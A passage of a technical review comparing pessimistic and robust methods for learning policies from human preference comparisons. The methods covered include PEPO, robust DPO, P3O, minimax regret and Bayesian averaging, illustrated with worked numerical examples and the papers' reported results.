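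### Combining policies trained on separate data

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption that limits χPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then corrects for the arbitrary constants in the policies' implied rewards and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns it.

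Suppose there are two policies and the correction makes no difference:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Y | 30% | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| W | 10% | 60% | 10% | 22% |

The most likely response differs between the two policies, and PEPO mostly produces the response that is fairly likely under both. Averaging the two policies would instead make W the most common response, at 35%. PEPO takes the minimum for each response separately, which makes it more cautious than the maximin rule.

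A language model has too many possible responses for a developer to compute these proportions, but the developer can still sample from them. One policy proposes a response, and the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, divided by the proposing policy's own probability for it. In the example, the sampler accepts 45% of proposals. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could decline to answer if the sampler accepts no proposal within a set number of attempts.

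For finite lists of prompts and responses, they prove that the shortfall in KL-penalised reward is at most of order

√(K × e^R × P × M² / N),

leaving out logarithms and powers of R. Here P is the number of prompts, M the number of responses, N the number of comparisons, and K the coverage of the comparison policy by the actual data. The developer doesn't need to know K or the distribution that produced the responses, and needs no convex reward class. But M² is enormous for free text. The theorem also calls for L = 3.5 × log(PM²/δ) policies, which is 75 for 100 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each and δ = 5%. The experiments with language models worked best with two or three, because each policy trains on only 1/L of the data.

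In a small simulation, the reference policy put almost all of its probability on a poor action, while the data mostly covered the best one. χPO treated the best action as uncertain and avoided it, whereas PEPO found it. With language models, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The version of DPO with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons was not the best one.

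At each method's best point in training, Llama trained with PEPO beat the initial model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus an imitation loss. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. χPO did better here than DPO with an imitation loss, but worse in Rashidinejad and Tian's tests on existing data, so the ranking of these methods probably depends on tuning as well as on their theory. Barla and colleagues also ran PEPO on a 34-billion-parameter model.

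These larger experiments combined the policies one token at a time. This is faster than sampling whole responses, but the theorem does not cover it. Memory is a smaller problem, because the policies share one frozen network and each adds only about 0.5% to 1.5% to its parameter count. The combined policy is a sampling procedure rather than a single network, so a developer cannot easily train it further.

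### Reweighting a trained policy

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) adjusts the policy for the worst case after DPO training. It lets each response's reward vary independently within an interval around its fitted value, so in the worst case every reward is at the lower end of its interval. The robust policy is therefore the DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(−u/β), where u is half the width of that response's interval, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

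The width of each interval comes from a graph in which responses are points and comparisons are links. A response with few links to the rest gets a wide interval. For A, B and C, u is 0.18, 0.17 and 0.34 times a common multiplier. If the multiplier is 4, β is 0.1 and the reference shares are equal, the reweighting changes the policy from choosing C 93% of the time to choosing A 98% of the time. The theory requires a chain of comparisons to connect every pair of responses to a prompt, which language-model data rarely provide.

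In a simulated grid world with risky and safe actions, the method earned 6.9% more than DPO and broke the safety constraint 73% less often. The language-model test is much weaker evidence. Ahmed and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and replaced the graph with a score for how ambiguous each prompt was. The policy's accuracy at ranking preferred responses stayed at 58%, and only the gap in log-probability widened. If the score is the same for every response to a prompt, rescaling cancels it, so the policy would not change.

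### The methods compared

In the table, "one policy" means that the guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy we want to match.

| Method | Plausible set | Added cost over DPO | Guarantee | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO (imitation loss) | All rewards in the class, weighted by fit to the data | One extra loss term | One policy; needs a convex reward class | 8 billion |
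| Pessimistic distillation | A list of reward models, widened by a forward KL penalty | Training the reward models and scoring the data once | Finite implied rewards; no bound on the shortfall | PaLM 2-XS (size not published) |
| χPO | Rewards close to the fitted one on the reference policy's responses | Almost none | One policy; data must come from the reference policy | 8 billion |
| POWER-DL | As for RPO, with entropy in place of the KL penalty | Updating the labels | One policy, for POWER alone; needs a convex reward class | 8 billion |
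| PEPO | Rewards implied by policies trained on separate parts of the data | Several small adapters and slower sampling | One policy; finite lists of prompts and responses | 34 billion |
| Robust DPO (Ahmed and colleagues) | A separate interval for each response | Reweighting after training | Intervals contain the true reward with high probability, if comparisons link all responses | 0.5 billion |

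## How cautious does the robust policy become, and when is that a mistake?

Methods for training a robust policy usually have a setting that controls caution, such as the weight ω on the imitation term in RPO. This setting plays the same role as the size of the plausible set. A set that is too small may leave out the true reward, in which case the guarantee fails, while a set that is too large yields a policy that improves little or not at all on the reference policy.

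### What happens as the set grows

The table shows the maximin policy for A, B and C when the reference policy always produces B. The ellipse's radius is in standard errors. The last column gives the policy's true reward if the true reward is 0.85 for A and 2 for C.

| Radius | Maximin policy | Worst-case gain | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always C | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | A 88%, C 12% | 0.76 | 0.99 |
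| 1 | A 93%, C 7% | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 1.96 | A 95%, C 5% | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 3 | A 95%, C 5% | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Always B | 0 | 0 |

A radius of half a standard error is enough to move the policy from C to A, and the policy barely changes between 0.5 and 3. At 4, the set includes a reward function under which neither A nor C is better than B, so the policy returns to B even though people preferred A in 70 of 100 comparisons.

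If C's true reward is 2, the maximin policy loses more than a point of reward even at a small radius, because it passes over a response with a good record.

The set is too large if it contains a function that gives every response the same reward, because then no policy has a positive worst-case gain over any reference. To exclude such a function, the slack ζ in the likelihood cut-off must be smaller than the fitted reward's advantage in log-likelihood over random guessing. For A, B and C this advantage is about 8.8, well above the ζ of 1.92 used earlier.

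### Choosing the size without a true reward

In theory, ζ should be a constant times log(M/δ), where M measures the size of the reward class and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues use this formula in their proofs in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but say the exact value cannot be estimated.

Taking the formula literally can prevent the policy from learning anything. For a reward with d features, log M grows roughly like d log n, where n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and a constant of 1, ζ is about 47,000. If the fitted reward correctly gives the better response in each pair a 70% chance of winning, its log-likelihood is only about 8,200 higher than that of guessing. The policy could not improve on the reference until the dataset reached about 670,000 comparisons. The usual large-sample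 approximation gives a ζ of about 2,100 for 95% coverage, which would allow the policy to move away from the reference, but that approximation is less reliable with so many features.

In practice, researchers replace ζ with a weight and tune it. Pace and colleagues subtract a multiple of the disagreement between reward models. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) tried seven weights from 1 to 64 on a summarisation task and kept the one that scored best with a separate language model as judge. In a small simulation, they used the smallest set that contained the true preferences. A developer needs a trusted judge to choose the weight this way, and needs to know the true preferences to choose the set.

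Held-out comparisons are a poor guide to how cautious the policy should be, because they come from the same kinds of pairs as the training data. They can show how well the reward model predicts preferences between responses like those in the data, but they give almost no evidence about how far to trust its scores for other kinds of response. Another option is to label the recorded pairs with a known reward function, as in the gold-model experiments, and choose the level of caution that works best under that function. This works only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones.

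### When pessimism cannot choose

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu study responses that are either acceptable (reward 1) or unacceptable (reward 0). The learner sees labelled responses to some prompts. For a new prompt, it receives several responses sampled from the reference policy and must pick an acceptable one. If each sample is acceptable with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) log(1/ε) samples include an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − ε.

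Their first example has two possible responses to every prompt, y₀ and y₁. Every reward function in the class gives y₀ a reward of 1, but the functions differ on which prompts y₁ also gets 1 for and which it gets 0 for. Always choosing y₀ is therefore correct and requires no data. However, a learner that fits one reward function and maximises it can fail on every new prompt. If y₁ is never acceptable, a function that gives it a reward of 1 only on unseen prompts still fits the labels perfectly. That function scores both responses equally on new prompts, so the learner may pick y₁. A pessimistic learner picks y₀ because its lowest plausible reward is 1, while the lowest for y₁ is 0.

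In the second example, each prompt has a numbered list of responses, and those up to an unknown cut-off are acceptable. For a new prompt, the reference policy produces only the last acceptable response and the first unacceptable one. Suppose there are 101 responses and the cut-off is equally likely to fall after any of the first 100. A learner that fixes a 0-or-1 reward function in advance and breaks ties at random picks correctly at most 50.5% of the time when both candidates are present. A pessimistic learner always picks correctly, because at least one candidate must be acceptable and so the lower-numbered one is acceptable under every remaining function. A fitted reward with more than two values could also succeed if it scored later responses lower, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether such rewards are enough in general.

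Pessimism fails in the third example, which adds one exception to the first. The exception is a single unknown prompt for which y₁ is certain to be acceptable and y₀ might not be. Any unseen prompt could be this one, so the lowest plausible reward is 0 for both responses.

The remedy is to learn comparisons and then hold a tournament:

1. From the labelled data, collect pairs in which exactly one response was acceptable.
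2. Train a model to predict which response in such a pair is the acceptable one.
3. For a new prompt, compare every pair of candidates and return the one with the most wins.

In the third example, the model learns to choose y₀, which is wrong for at most one prompt. More generally, if the model correctly ranks every pair with exactly one acceptable response, the tournament winner must be acceptable, because with b unacceptable candidates, each acceptable candidate beats all b of them, while an unacceptable one can beat at most the other b − 1.

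Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed exactly when there is a limit on how many pairs' winners can vary independently across the reward class. This limit is 0 in the first two examples and 1 in the third. Their theorem applies when responses are labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and they leave the version with human comparisons open.

The failure in the third example is worst when a pessimistic method takes the minimum reward separately for each response. Choosing y₀ and y₁ with equal probability guarantees an average reward of at least one half, because at least one of them is acceptable. The maximin rule does better if it applies a single reward function to all prompts. Only one prompt can be the exception, so with 1,000 equally likely unseen prompts, always choosing y₀ guarantees an average reward of 0.999.

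### When the adversary can choose any response

Some developers fit a preference function p(y, y′), which gives the probability that people prefer y to y′, instead of a reward function. Unlike a reward function, it can represent cycles, in which people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. These developers then usually look for a policy that no other policy beats on average.

The obvious cautious version is to choose the policy π that maximises

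min over opponents π′, min over plausible p of p(π, π′),

where p(π, π′) is the chance that a response from π beats one from π′. Gupta and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. Suppose people always prefer y₁ to y₂, and nobody has compared y₃ with anything. The adversary chooses both the opponent and the preference function, so it has two strong options:

- It can always play y₃ and assume that y₃ beats the others. The policy's chance of winning is then half its probability of producing y₃.
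- It can always play y₁ and assume that y₁ beats y₃. The policy's chance of winning is then half its probability of producing y₁.

The robust policy does best by producing y₁ and y₃ half the time each, which guarantees a win rate of one quarter. Caution therefore leads it to produce y₃, which has no supporting data, half the time. If y₁ always beats y₃, always producing y₁ would win 75% of comparisons with this policy, and more comparisons of y₁ with y₂ would not help.

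The maximin rule for rewards avoids this problem because it measures gains over a fixed reference policy. With y₂ as the reference, y₃ would have a very low worst-case reward and the policy would always produce y₁. Earlier guarantees for the preference version require the data to determine how the final policy compares with every possible response, which is unrealistic for text.

Gupta and colleagues solve the problem by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover well. On responses from these policies, the mean squared disagreement between any two plausible preference functions is at most C times as large as on the recorded pairs. Every policy that produces each response at most √C times as often as it appears in the data meets this condition. In the example, the opponent can use only y₁ and y₂, so the best policy always produces y₁.

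The resulting policy's true win rate against any well-covered policy is at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε),

where ε bounds the average disagreement between plausible functions on recorded pairs. The bound is loose. With C = 4 and an average disagreement of only 0.1 percentage points, it guarantees a win rate of 37%.

### What P3O and PRPO achieved

The practical algorithm, P3O, trains a policy and a preference model against each other. Each step has three parts:

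1. Update the policy to win more often against the opponent, less a small KL penalty.
2. Update the preference model to lower the policy's win rate, while keeping its predictions on pairs like the recorded ones close to the fitted model's.
3. Update the opponent, which is a moving average of past policies, optionally mixed with the policy that produced the data.

PRPO is the same algorithm, but it uses a reward function and the Bradley-Terry model instead of the preference model. Both algorithms only approximate the restricted game. Gupta and colleagues note that their simplified objective is an upper bound on the intended one, so maximising it is not equivalent to maximising the intended objective.

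They trained a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter policy to write assistant replies. The table shows how often P3O beat the other methods, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. In the last column, the judge was also instructed to favour brevity.

| Opponent | Summaries | Helpful replies | Helpful and concise replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% | 60% |
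| REINFORCE (one fitted reward) | 63% | 54% | 60% |
| Nash-EMA (fixed preference model) | 66% | 33% | 59% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% | 51% |

Comparing P3O with Nash-EMA gives the clearest measure of the effect of caution, because Nash-EMA also trains against a moving average of past policies but keeps the preference model fixed. P3O clearly beat Nash-EMA on summaries but lost two-thirds of the comparisons on helpfulness. Nash-EMA's replies were 40% to 50% longer than P3O's, and more than half were lists. The judge may favour such replies, as the preference model does. If users like them too, P3O was too cautious; if not, it was right to avoid them. The result for concise replies doesn't settle this, because that comparison has a different goal. PRPO also lost narrowly to REINFORCE on helpfulness, winning 46% of comparisons.

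The summarisation results are stronger. P3O's summaries settled at about the same length as the preferred summaries in the data, while the non-pessimistic methods produced longer ones. The table uses each method's best checkpoint, which a developer could not identify without a judge. At the end of training, P3O's win rate against DPO was even higher, at 72%.

These experiments did not test the restriction on the opponent. Gupta and colleagues left the data policy out of the mixture because it was similar to the reference policy. The results are therefore better evidence for training against an adversarial preference model than for the restricted game.

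Caution based on the data may allow more learning than a KL penalty. P3O used a KL coefficient of 0.00001, whereas REINFORCE performed best at 0.1 and DPO at 1 on summaries. Xu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as over-pessimistic because it also rules out good policies that are far from the reference policy.

### Using the plausible set to choose new comparisons

More comparisons can make the policy less cautious, but only if they compare the right responses. In the three-response example, every plausible function ranks either A or C highest, so the open question is which of the two is better. Suppose people compared A and C directly 12 times and preferred C in 10. Every function in the updated ellipse would then rank C above A. With B as the reference, the maximin policy would always produce C, and its worst-case gain would rise from 0.44 to 0.81. Twelve more comparisons of A with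 B, at the same win rate as before, would raise the worst-case gain only to 0.46.

Pace and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, Sim-OPRL, for learners that have recorded behaviour but cannot experiment. People can still judge new pairs of trajectories, including simulated ones. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Learn from the records how actions change the state.
2. Fit a reward to the comparisons so far and keep the plausible alternatives.
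3. Find the policies that are best under at least one plausible reward function.
4. Choose the two policies whose simulated trajectories the plausible functions disagree about most, and ask an expert to compare a trajectory from each.

After repeating steps 2 to 4, the developer trains a pessimistic policy on the results. The choice of questions is optimistic about rewards, because a policy qualifies if any plausible reward function favours it. The choice is still pessimistic about how actions change the state, which avoids wasting questions on behaviour that the simulator predicts poorly. Good questions remove the coverage coefficient for rewards from the theoretical bound, but not the one for state changes.

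A simpler strategy is to have an expert compare the recorded trajectories on which the plausible reward functions disagree most. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, this strategy needed 642 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, while Sim-OPRL needed 225. The difference was smaller in a grid world, where the simpler strategy needed 66 comparisons and Sim-OPRL needed 49. Comparing two poor treatments wastes the expert's time if neither could be the best, even when the reward functions disagree about them.

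Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, apply a similar principle to pairs of recorded trajectories. They train several reward models on resampled comparisons, then train a value function for each model. They select the pair of trajectories for which two value functions disagree most about the difference in value. Using differences cancels any constant offset between the two functions.

OPRIDE also uses the learned reward cautiously. Where the value estimates vary most, it reduces the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count. Yang and colleagues tested the two components on seven robot-arm tasks with a budget of ten comparisons. Their scores average as follows:

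| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither component | 46 |
| Caution, random questions | 58 |
| Caution, questions with the most disagreement about reward | 57 |
| Caution, OPRIDE's questions | 83 |

Choosing better questions added about twice as much as caution did. Much of this came from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping, where the other methods mostly failed.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu and colleagues choose the annotator as well as the comparison. They allow each annotator's reliability to vary by subject, so an economist might judge an answer about petrol prices and a musician might judge one about jazz. At each step, they select the annotator and comparison that together most reduce the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. This improves the reward estimate overall, whereas Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE concentrate on the uncertainty that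 affects which policy is best. The theory assumes the annotators' reliabilities are known, but developers would have to estimate them from earlier judgements.

### Caution or exploration?

Caution is most justified when mistakes are serious, the reference policy is acceptable and no further feedback will arrive. Pace and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where a wrong dose can kill a patient. Choosing an uncertain treatment because it might be excellent makes little sense if nobody will learn from the result. A cautious policy may miss a better treatment, but a reference policy based on current practice limits the harm.

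When mistakes are minor and feedback continues, the same caution can lose a lot of reward. In the three-response example, C is at most 2.05 points worse than A according to the 95% interval, so trying C 100 times would lose at most about 205 points. If C's true reward turned out to be 2, switching to it would gain 1.15 points on every later response, or 11,500 points over 10,000 responses. But if later comparisons come only from the policy's own responses, a policy that always produces A will never generate the data about C needed to correct the mistake.

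The value of caution also depends on whether rarely compared responses tend to be good. Gupta and colleagues simulated three responses, one of which seldom appeared in the data. Their restricted method did well when that response was worse than the others, especially when it was very rare. When it was better, methods without pessimism could learn to use it correctly from even a little data. A developer might expect rare responses to be poor if the data came from a competent policy, but not if the data came from a weak model that seldom produced good answers.

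For language models, developers can often explore without deploying a risky policy. They can show annotators a few of its responses and keep the cautious policy in use until the comparisons justify a change. This mainly takes annotators' time.

Exploration is harder when the quality of an action depends on what happens next. An expert can judge a simulated course of treatment, but the simulation may be wrong. In the sepsis experiment, a method that could try treatments in the true environment needed 75 comparisons, a third as many as Sim-OPRL. In a real hospital, the extra 150 comparisons would be well worth collecting to avoid testing uncertain treatments on patients.

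## Should the policy guard against low value, guard against regret, or average over rewards?

The maximin rule measures a policy against a fixed reference, so it can pass over a response that might have been much better. In the three-response example, with B as the reference, the maximin policy produces A about 95% of the time, although C could be up to 2.55 points better than A. The two main alternatives are minimax regret, which limits how far the policy can fall short of the best policy available, and averaging, which gives each reward function a probability and maximises the expected reward.

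### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage described minimax regret in the early 1950s. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to uncertain rewards and remark that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. They define it in three steps:

1. The regret of policy π under reward function r is the value of the best policy for r minus J(π, r).
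2. The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over the plausible set.
3. The rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

Regret is the difference between the best policy's value and the chosen policy's value under the same reward function, so any constant added to the reward cancels. Minimising maximum regret therefore needs no reference policy. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of 1 and the true reward is among those the data support, no other policy can beat it by more than 1 under the true reward.

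In the three-response example, always producing A has a maximum regret of 2.55, because C could be that much better, and always producing C has a maximum regret of 2.05, because A could be that much better. A policy that produces A with probability p and C otherwise has a regret of at most 2.55p if C is the better response and 2.05(1 − p) if A is. The maximum regret is smallest when these two bounds are equal, which happens when p is about 0.45. The minimax-regret policy therefore produces A about 45% of the time and C about 55%, with a maximum regret of 1.14.

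The 1.14 is an average over the policy's random choices, so a user who receives A may get a response 2.55 points worse than C. If the policy had to give the same response every time, the rule would select C, as maximising the fitted reward does. The mixed policy could also earn 0.28 less than always producing B, whereas the maximin policy is guaranteed to earn 0.44 more.

Minimax regret looks better in the earlier two-action example from Liu, Snyder and Wei. There, the maximin policy mixes x and y equally and could lose 0.5 points, while the minimax-regret policy produces x 98% of the time and loses at most 0.02 points under either reward function.

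Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 small random decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. They asked a simulated user questions such as whether a given reward was at least some number, and recomputed the policies after each answer. The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the best policy under the true reward. When the regret calculation also guided the questions, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The reward intervals still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the remaining uncertainty did not affect the choice of policy.

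That setting was favourable because the user gave accurate answers about any reward, which are not available from a fixed set of comparisons. Minimax regret was also harder to compute. Finding the maximin policy required solving two linear programs, while computing minimax regret exactly required solving a series of mixed-integer programs and was feasible only for small problems.

### Responses that nobody has compared

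Minimax regret can favour a response because nobody has compared it with the others. Suppose D replaces C in the example, no comparison includes D, and the developer assumes only that D's reward is within 5 points of B's. D could then be anywhere from 6.28 points worse than A to 4.58 points better. The minimax-regret policy produces D 42% of the time. If the developer allowed a difference of 50 points instead of 5, D's share would rise to 49%. The maximin rule with B as the reference would always produce A.

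Gupta and colleagues found the same problem with preference functions when the opposing policy could choose any response. Their remedy also works here. If we measure regret only against policies that the data cover, the comparison excludes D and the policy always produces A.

### A regret bonus for language models

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) adapts minimax regret to language models. It starts with the set of distributions over reward functions that lie within a given Wasserstein distance of the fitted reward. This distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Only the average reward affects a policy's value, so for each prompt the set reduces to every assignment of rewards to responses whose absolute differences from the fitted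 rewards add up to at most a budget b.

Write r̂ᵢ for the fitted reward of response i and πᵢ for its probability. The policy's maximum regret for the prompt is then

b + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − bπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ.

In the worst case, the whole budget goes to the response with the highest r̂ᵢ − bπᵢ. Raising a response's reward by b raises the value of the best alternative by b, but the policy's own value by only bπᵢ. Regret is therefore largest when the raised response already scores well and the policy seldom produces it. With b = 1, a policy that always produces C has a maximum regret of 0.75, which occurs if A's reward is 1.85 instead of 0.85.

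The best policy follows what Wang and colleagues call a water-filling rule, which sets a threshold t. Each response other than the top-scoring one gets a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/b if its fitted reward r̂ᵢ exceeds t, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more responses get a nonzero probability. With b = 1, t is 0.47 and the maximum regret falls to 0.47.

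The table compares this policy with one that maximises the worst-case value over the same set.

| Budget b | Lowest maximum regret | Highest worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always C | Always C |
| 1 | A 37%, C 63% | A 50%, C 50% |
| 3 | A 40%, B 12%, C 48% | A third each |

Neither policy accounts for how many comparisons each response has. The set allows the same error for A, with a hundred comparisons, as for C, with four. The regret policy therefore never produces A more often than C, whatever the budget. Once b exceeds 1.95, it also produces B, although a hundred comparisons show B is worse than A. The worst-case-value policy in the table uses no reference policy either, so it differs from the maximin policy of Zhan and colleagues in both the set and the objective.

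A language model has too many responses to apply water-filling directly, so Wang and colleagues change the reward in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The regret version first adds a bonus to each response's score:

b × exp((r̂ᵢ − bπᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((r̂ⱼ − bπⱼ)/τ),

where τ controls how evenly the bonus is spread. Suppose the policy currently produces A 8% of the time, B 2% and C 90%. With b and τ both at 1, the bonus is 0.49 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.28 for C, which slows the movement towards C.

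In practice, the sum covers only the sampled responses, with importance weights to correct for how they were sampled. Whole-response probabilities are tiny, so the algorithm rescales them to add up to one within each group. The budget grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy because the reward model is expected to become less reliable as the policy moves away. This adds little computation, since GRPO already calculates the rewards and probabilities.

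### What the regret experiment found

Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from a public set of assistant dialogues. The fitted reward model had about 184 million parameters. A larger held-out reward model served as the judge and agreed with the fitted model on 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with each of five random seeds. The table gives each method's highest score from the judge, measured as an improvement over the initial policy.

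| Method | Peak judge score | KL divergence at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, bonus spread over the group, growing budget | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Regret, bonus given to one response | 1.17 | 29 |
| Ensemble mean minus a variance penalty | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |

The best regret method scored 1.43, which was 0.16 ahead of GRPO and 0.64 ahead of the worst-case-value method, at 0.79. However, giving the whole bonus to one response, the most direct translation of the theory, did worse than GRPO. The smoothing and the growing budget therefore matter as much as the choice of regret. The worst-case-value method used a fixed budget, so it differed from the best regret method in more than its decision rule.

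The judge never updated a policy, but it affected the results in other ways. It labelled the 20,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune the fitted reward model. Their procedure also compares the two models' scores on a pilot sample to set the initial budget, and uses the judge's scores on held-out prompts to tune the other settings. Finding the peak in each run also requires the judge. A developer with only offline comparisons has no such judge, and a developer who had one might prefer to train on its scores.

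None of the methods used a KL penalty, the standard defence against overoptimisation, even though Xu and colleagues found that ordinary training with a KL penalty nearly matched their pessimistic reward model. The regret method's advantage depended on the quality of the fitted reward. All the methods gave similar results with a larger reward model that agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs, but differed more with one that agreed on 73.6%.

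If the true reward ranks every response in the same order as the fitted reward, one theorem shows that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy. This doesn't establish that regret is the better choice. Under the same assumption, the response with the highest fitted reward is also the best one, so always choosing it would earn at least as much as either policy. In the three-response example, the theorem applies only if C is better than A, which the data don't settle. If A's true reward is 0.85 and C's is 0, the b = 1 policies in the first table earn 0.32 with the regret rule and 0.42 with the worst-case-value rule.

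Wang and colleagues also compare the two rules' guarantees. The bound for worst-case value depends on how well the data cover the best policy, while the bound for regret depends on how that policy differs from every other policy that could be best under some plausible reward. If these policies are similar, the responses they share cancel out and the regret bound can be tighter.

The guarantee for minimax regret can also be much looser than the one for worst-case value. In the three-response example, A makes up 48% of the recorded responses and C makes up 2%. If always producing A is truly best, the coverage coefficient is about 2 for worst-case value and 52 for regret, because the regret guarantee also depends on coverage of always producing C, which might have been best. Minimax regret therefore loses an advantage of maximin, which needs good coverage only of the policy we want to match.

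### Averaging over plausible rewards

A Bayesian developer starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for rewards inferred from an expert's actions, and the same approach works with comparisons. The risk-neutral rule chooses the policy with the highest average value over the posterior. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward,

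average over r of J(π, r) = J(π, r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward function, or posterior mean. The rule therefore trains the policy on a single reward function, as the usual method does. The difference is that the prior pulls poorly measured rewards towards its own centre.

Suppose the rewards of A and C have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and B's reward is still 0. Under the normal approximation behind the ellipse, the posterior mean is the fitted reward multiplied by I/(I + 1), where I is the Fisher information from the comparisons. This gives 0.85 × 21/22 = 0.81 for A and 1.10 × 0.75/1.75 = 0.47 for C. An exact calculation gives 0.82 and 0.53. The rule therefore always produces A, without considering any worst case.

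The table compares the four policies. The middle columns use the ellipse, and the last two assume that A's true reward is 0.85.

| Rule | Policy | Lowest gain over B | Maximum regret | True reward if C's is 0 | True reward if C's is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | Always C | −1.16 | 2.05 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Maximin, B as reference | A 95%, C 5% | 0.44 | 2.4 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Minimax regret | A 45%, C 55% | −0.28 | 1.14 | 0.38 | 1.49 |
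| Posterior mean | Always A | 0.42 | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Averaging also makes the policy less likely to select a response that won its comparisons by luck. In the earlier case of ten responses like C, each with a true reward of 0, the fitted reward ranks at least one of them above A 98% of the time, because three wins out of four are enough. Under the prior above, a response with three wins ranks below A, but one with four wins has a posterior mean of 1.10 and ranks above A. The chance that at least one of the ten wins all four comparisons is 48%, which is still high because rewards vary much more under the prior than among these ten responses.

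The result depends heavily on the prior when data are scarce. If the prior's standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, the posterior means would be about 0.84 for A and 0.96 for C, so the rule would choose C. If nobody has compared a response, and its reward is independent of the others in the prior, its posterior mean equals its prior mean. Centring the prior on B's reward therefore means assuming that unfamiliar responses are, on average, no better than B.

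With neural networks, developers can approximate the posterior mean by averaging an ensemble's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean beat the minimum in most of their best-of-n tests, which is some evidence for averaging. The ensemble mean did poorly in the regret experiment, but its five members were smaller networks than the main reward model. An ensemble mean can also fail to move C's reward towards the prior, because averaging changes nothing if every training run gives C the same fitted reward.

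### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with protection against bad outcomes. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × average value + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk.

Conditional value at risk is the policy's average value over the least favourable share of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. Setting λ = 1 gives the risk-neutral rule, while λ = 0 optimises only the average over that share. Brown and colleagues prefer this measure to the 5% quantile because the quantile doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below it are and is computationally hard to optimise. BROIL can be solved as a linear program when the number of states is finite and the dynamics are known. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL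 to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

BROIL is closely related to the maximin rule. If the posterior is normal and BROIL guards against the worst 5% of outcomes, its objective is the average value minus 2.06(1 − λ) standard deviations. This equals the worst-case value over an ellipse with a radius of 2.06(1 − λ), so raising λ has the same effect as shrinking the plausible set. In the three-response example with a very wide prior, λ = 1 gives the policy that always produces C. At λ = 0.76, the radius is about 0.5 and the policy already produces A 88% of the time. The two rules differ more when the posterior is skewed or has several peaks.

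Brown and colleagues illustrate a skewed case with a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. The policy never replaces parts at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it always replaces them in the oldest of four age groups and sometimes in the middle two. Intermediate settings of λ slightly lower average value but greatly reduce losses in the worst 1% of cases.

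A second test used a grid where an expert had shown a route over white cells only, so the reward for entering red cells was uncertain. When BROIL measured gains over the expert and λ was 0, its policy avoided red cells completely. When it measured absolute value, its policy took a shortcut through one. The choice of reference therefore matters for BROIL as well. Both versions did better than a fully adversarial method and a risk-neutral one, but Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on rewards drawn from the same posterior that BROIL used for optimisation. The results show that the optimisation works as intended, but not whether the posterior is right.

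### Averaging when the policy can adapt

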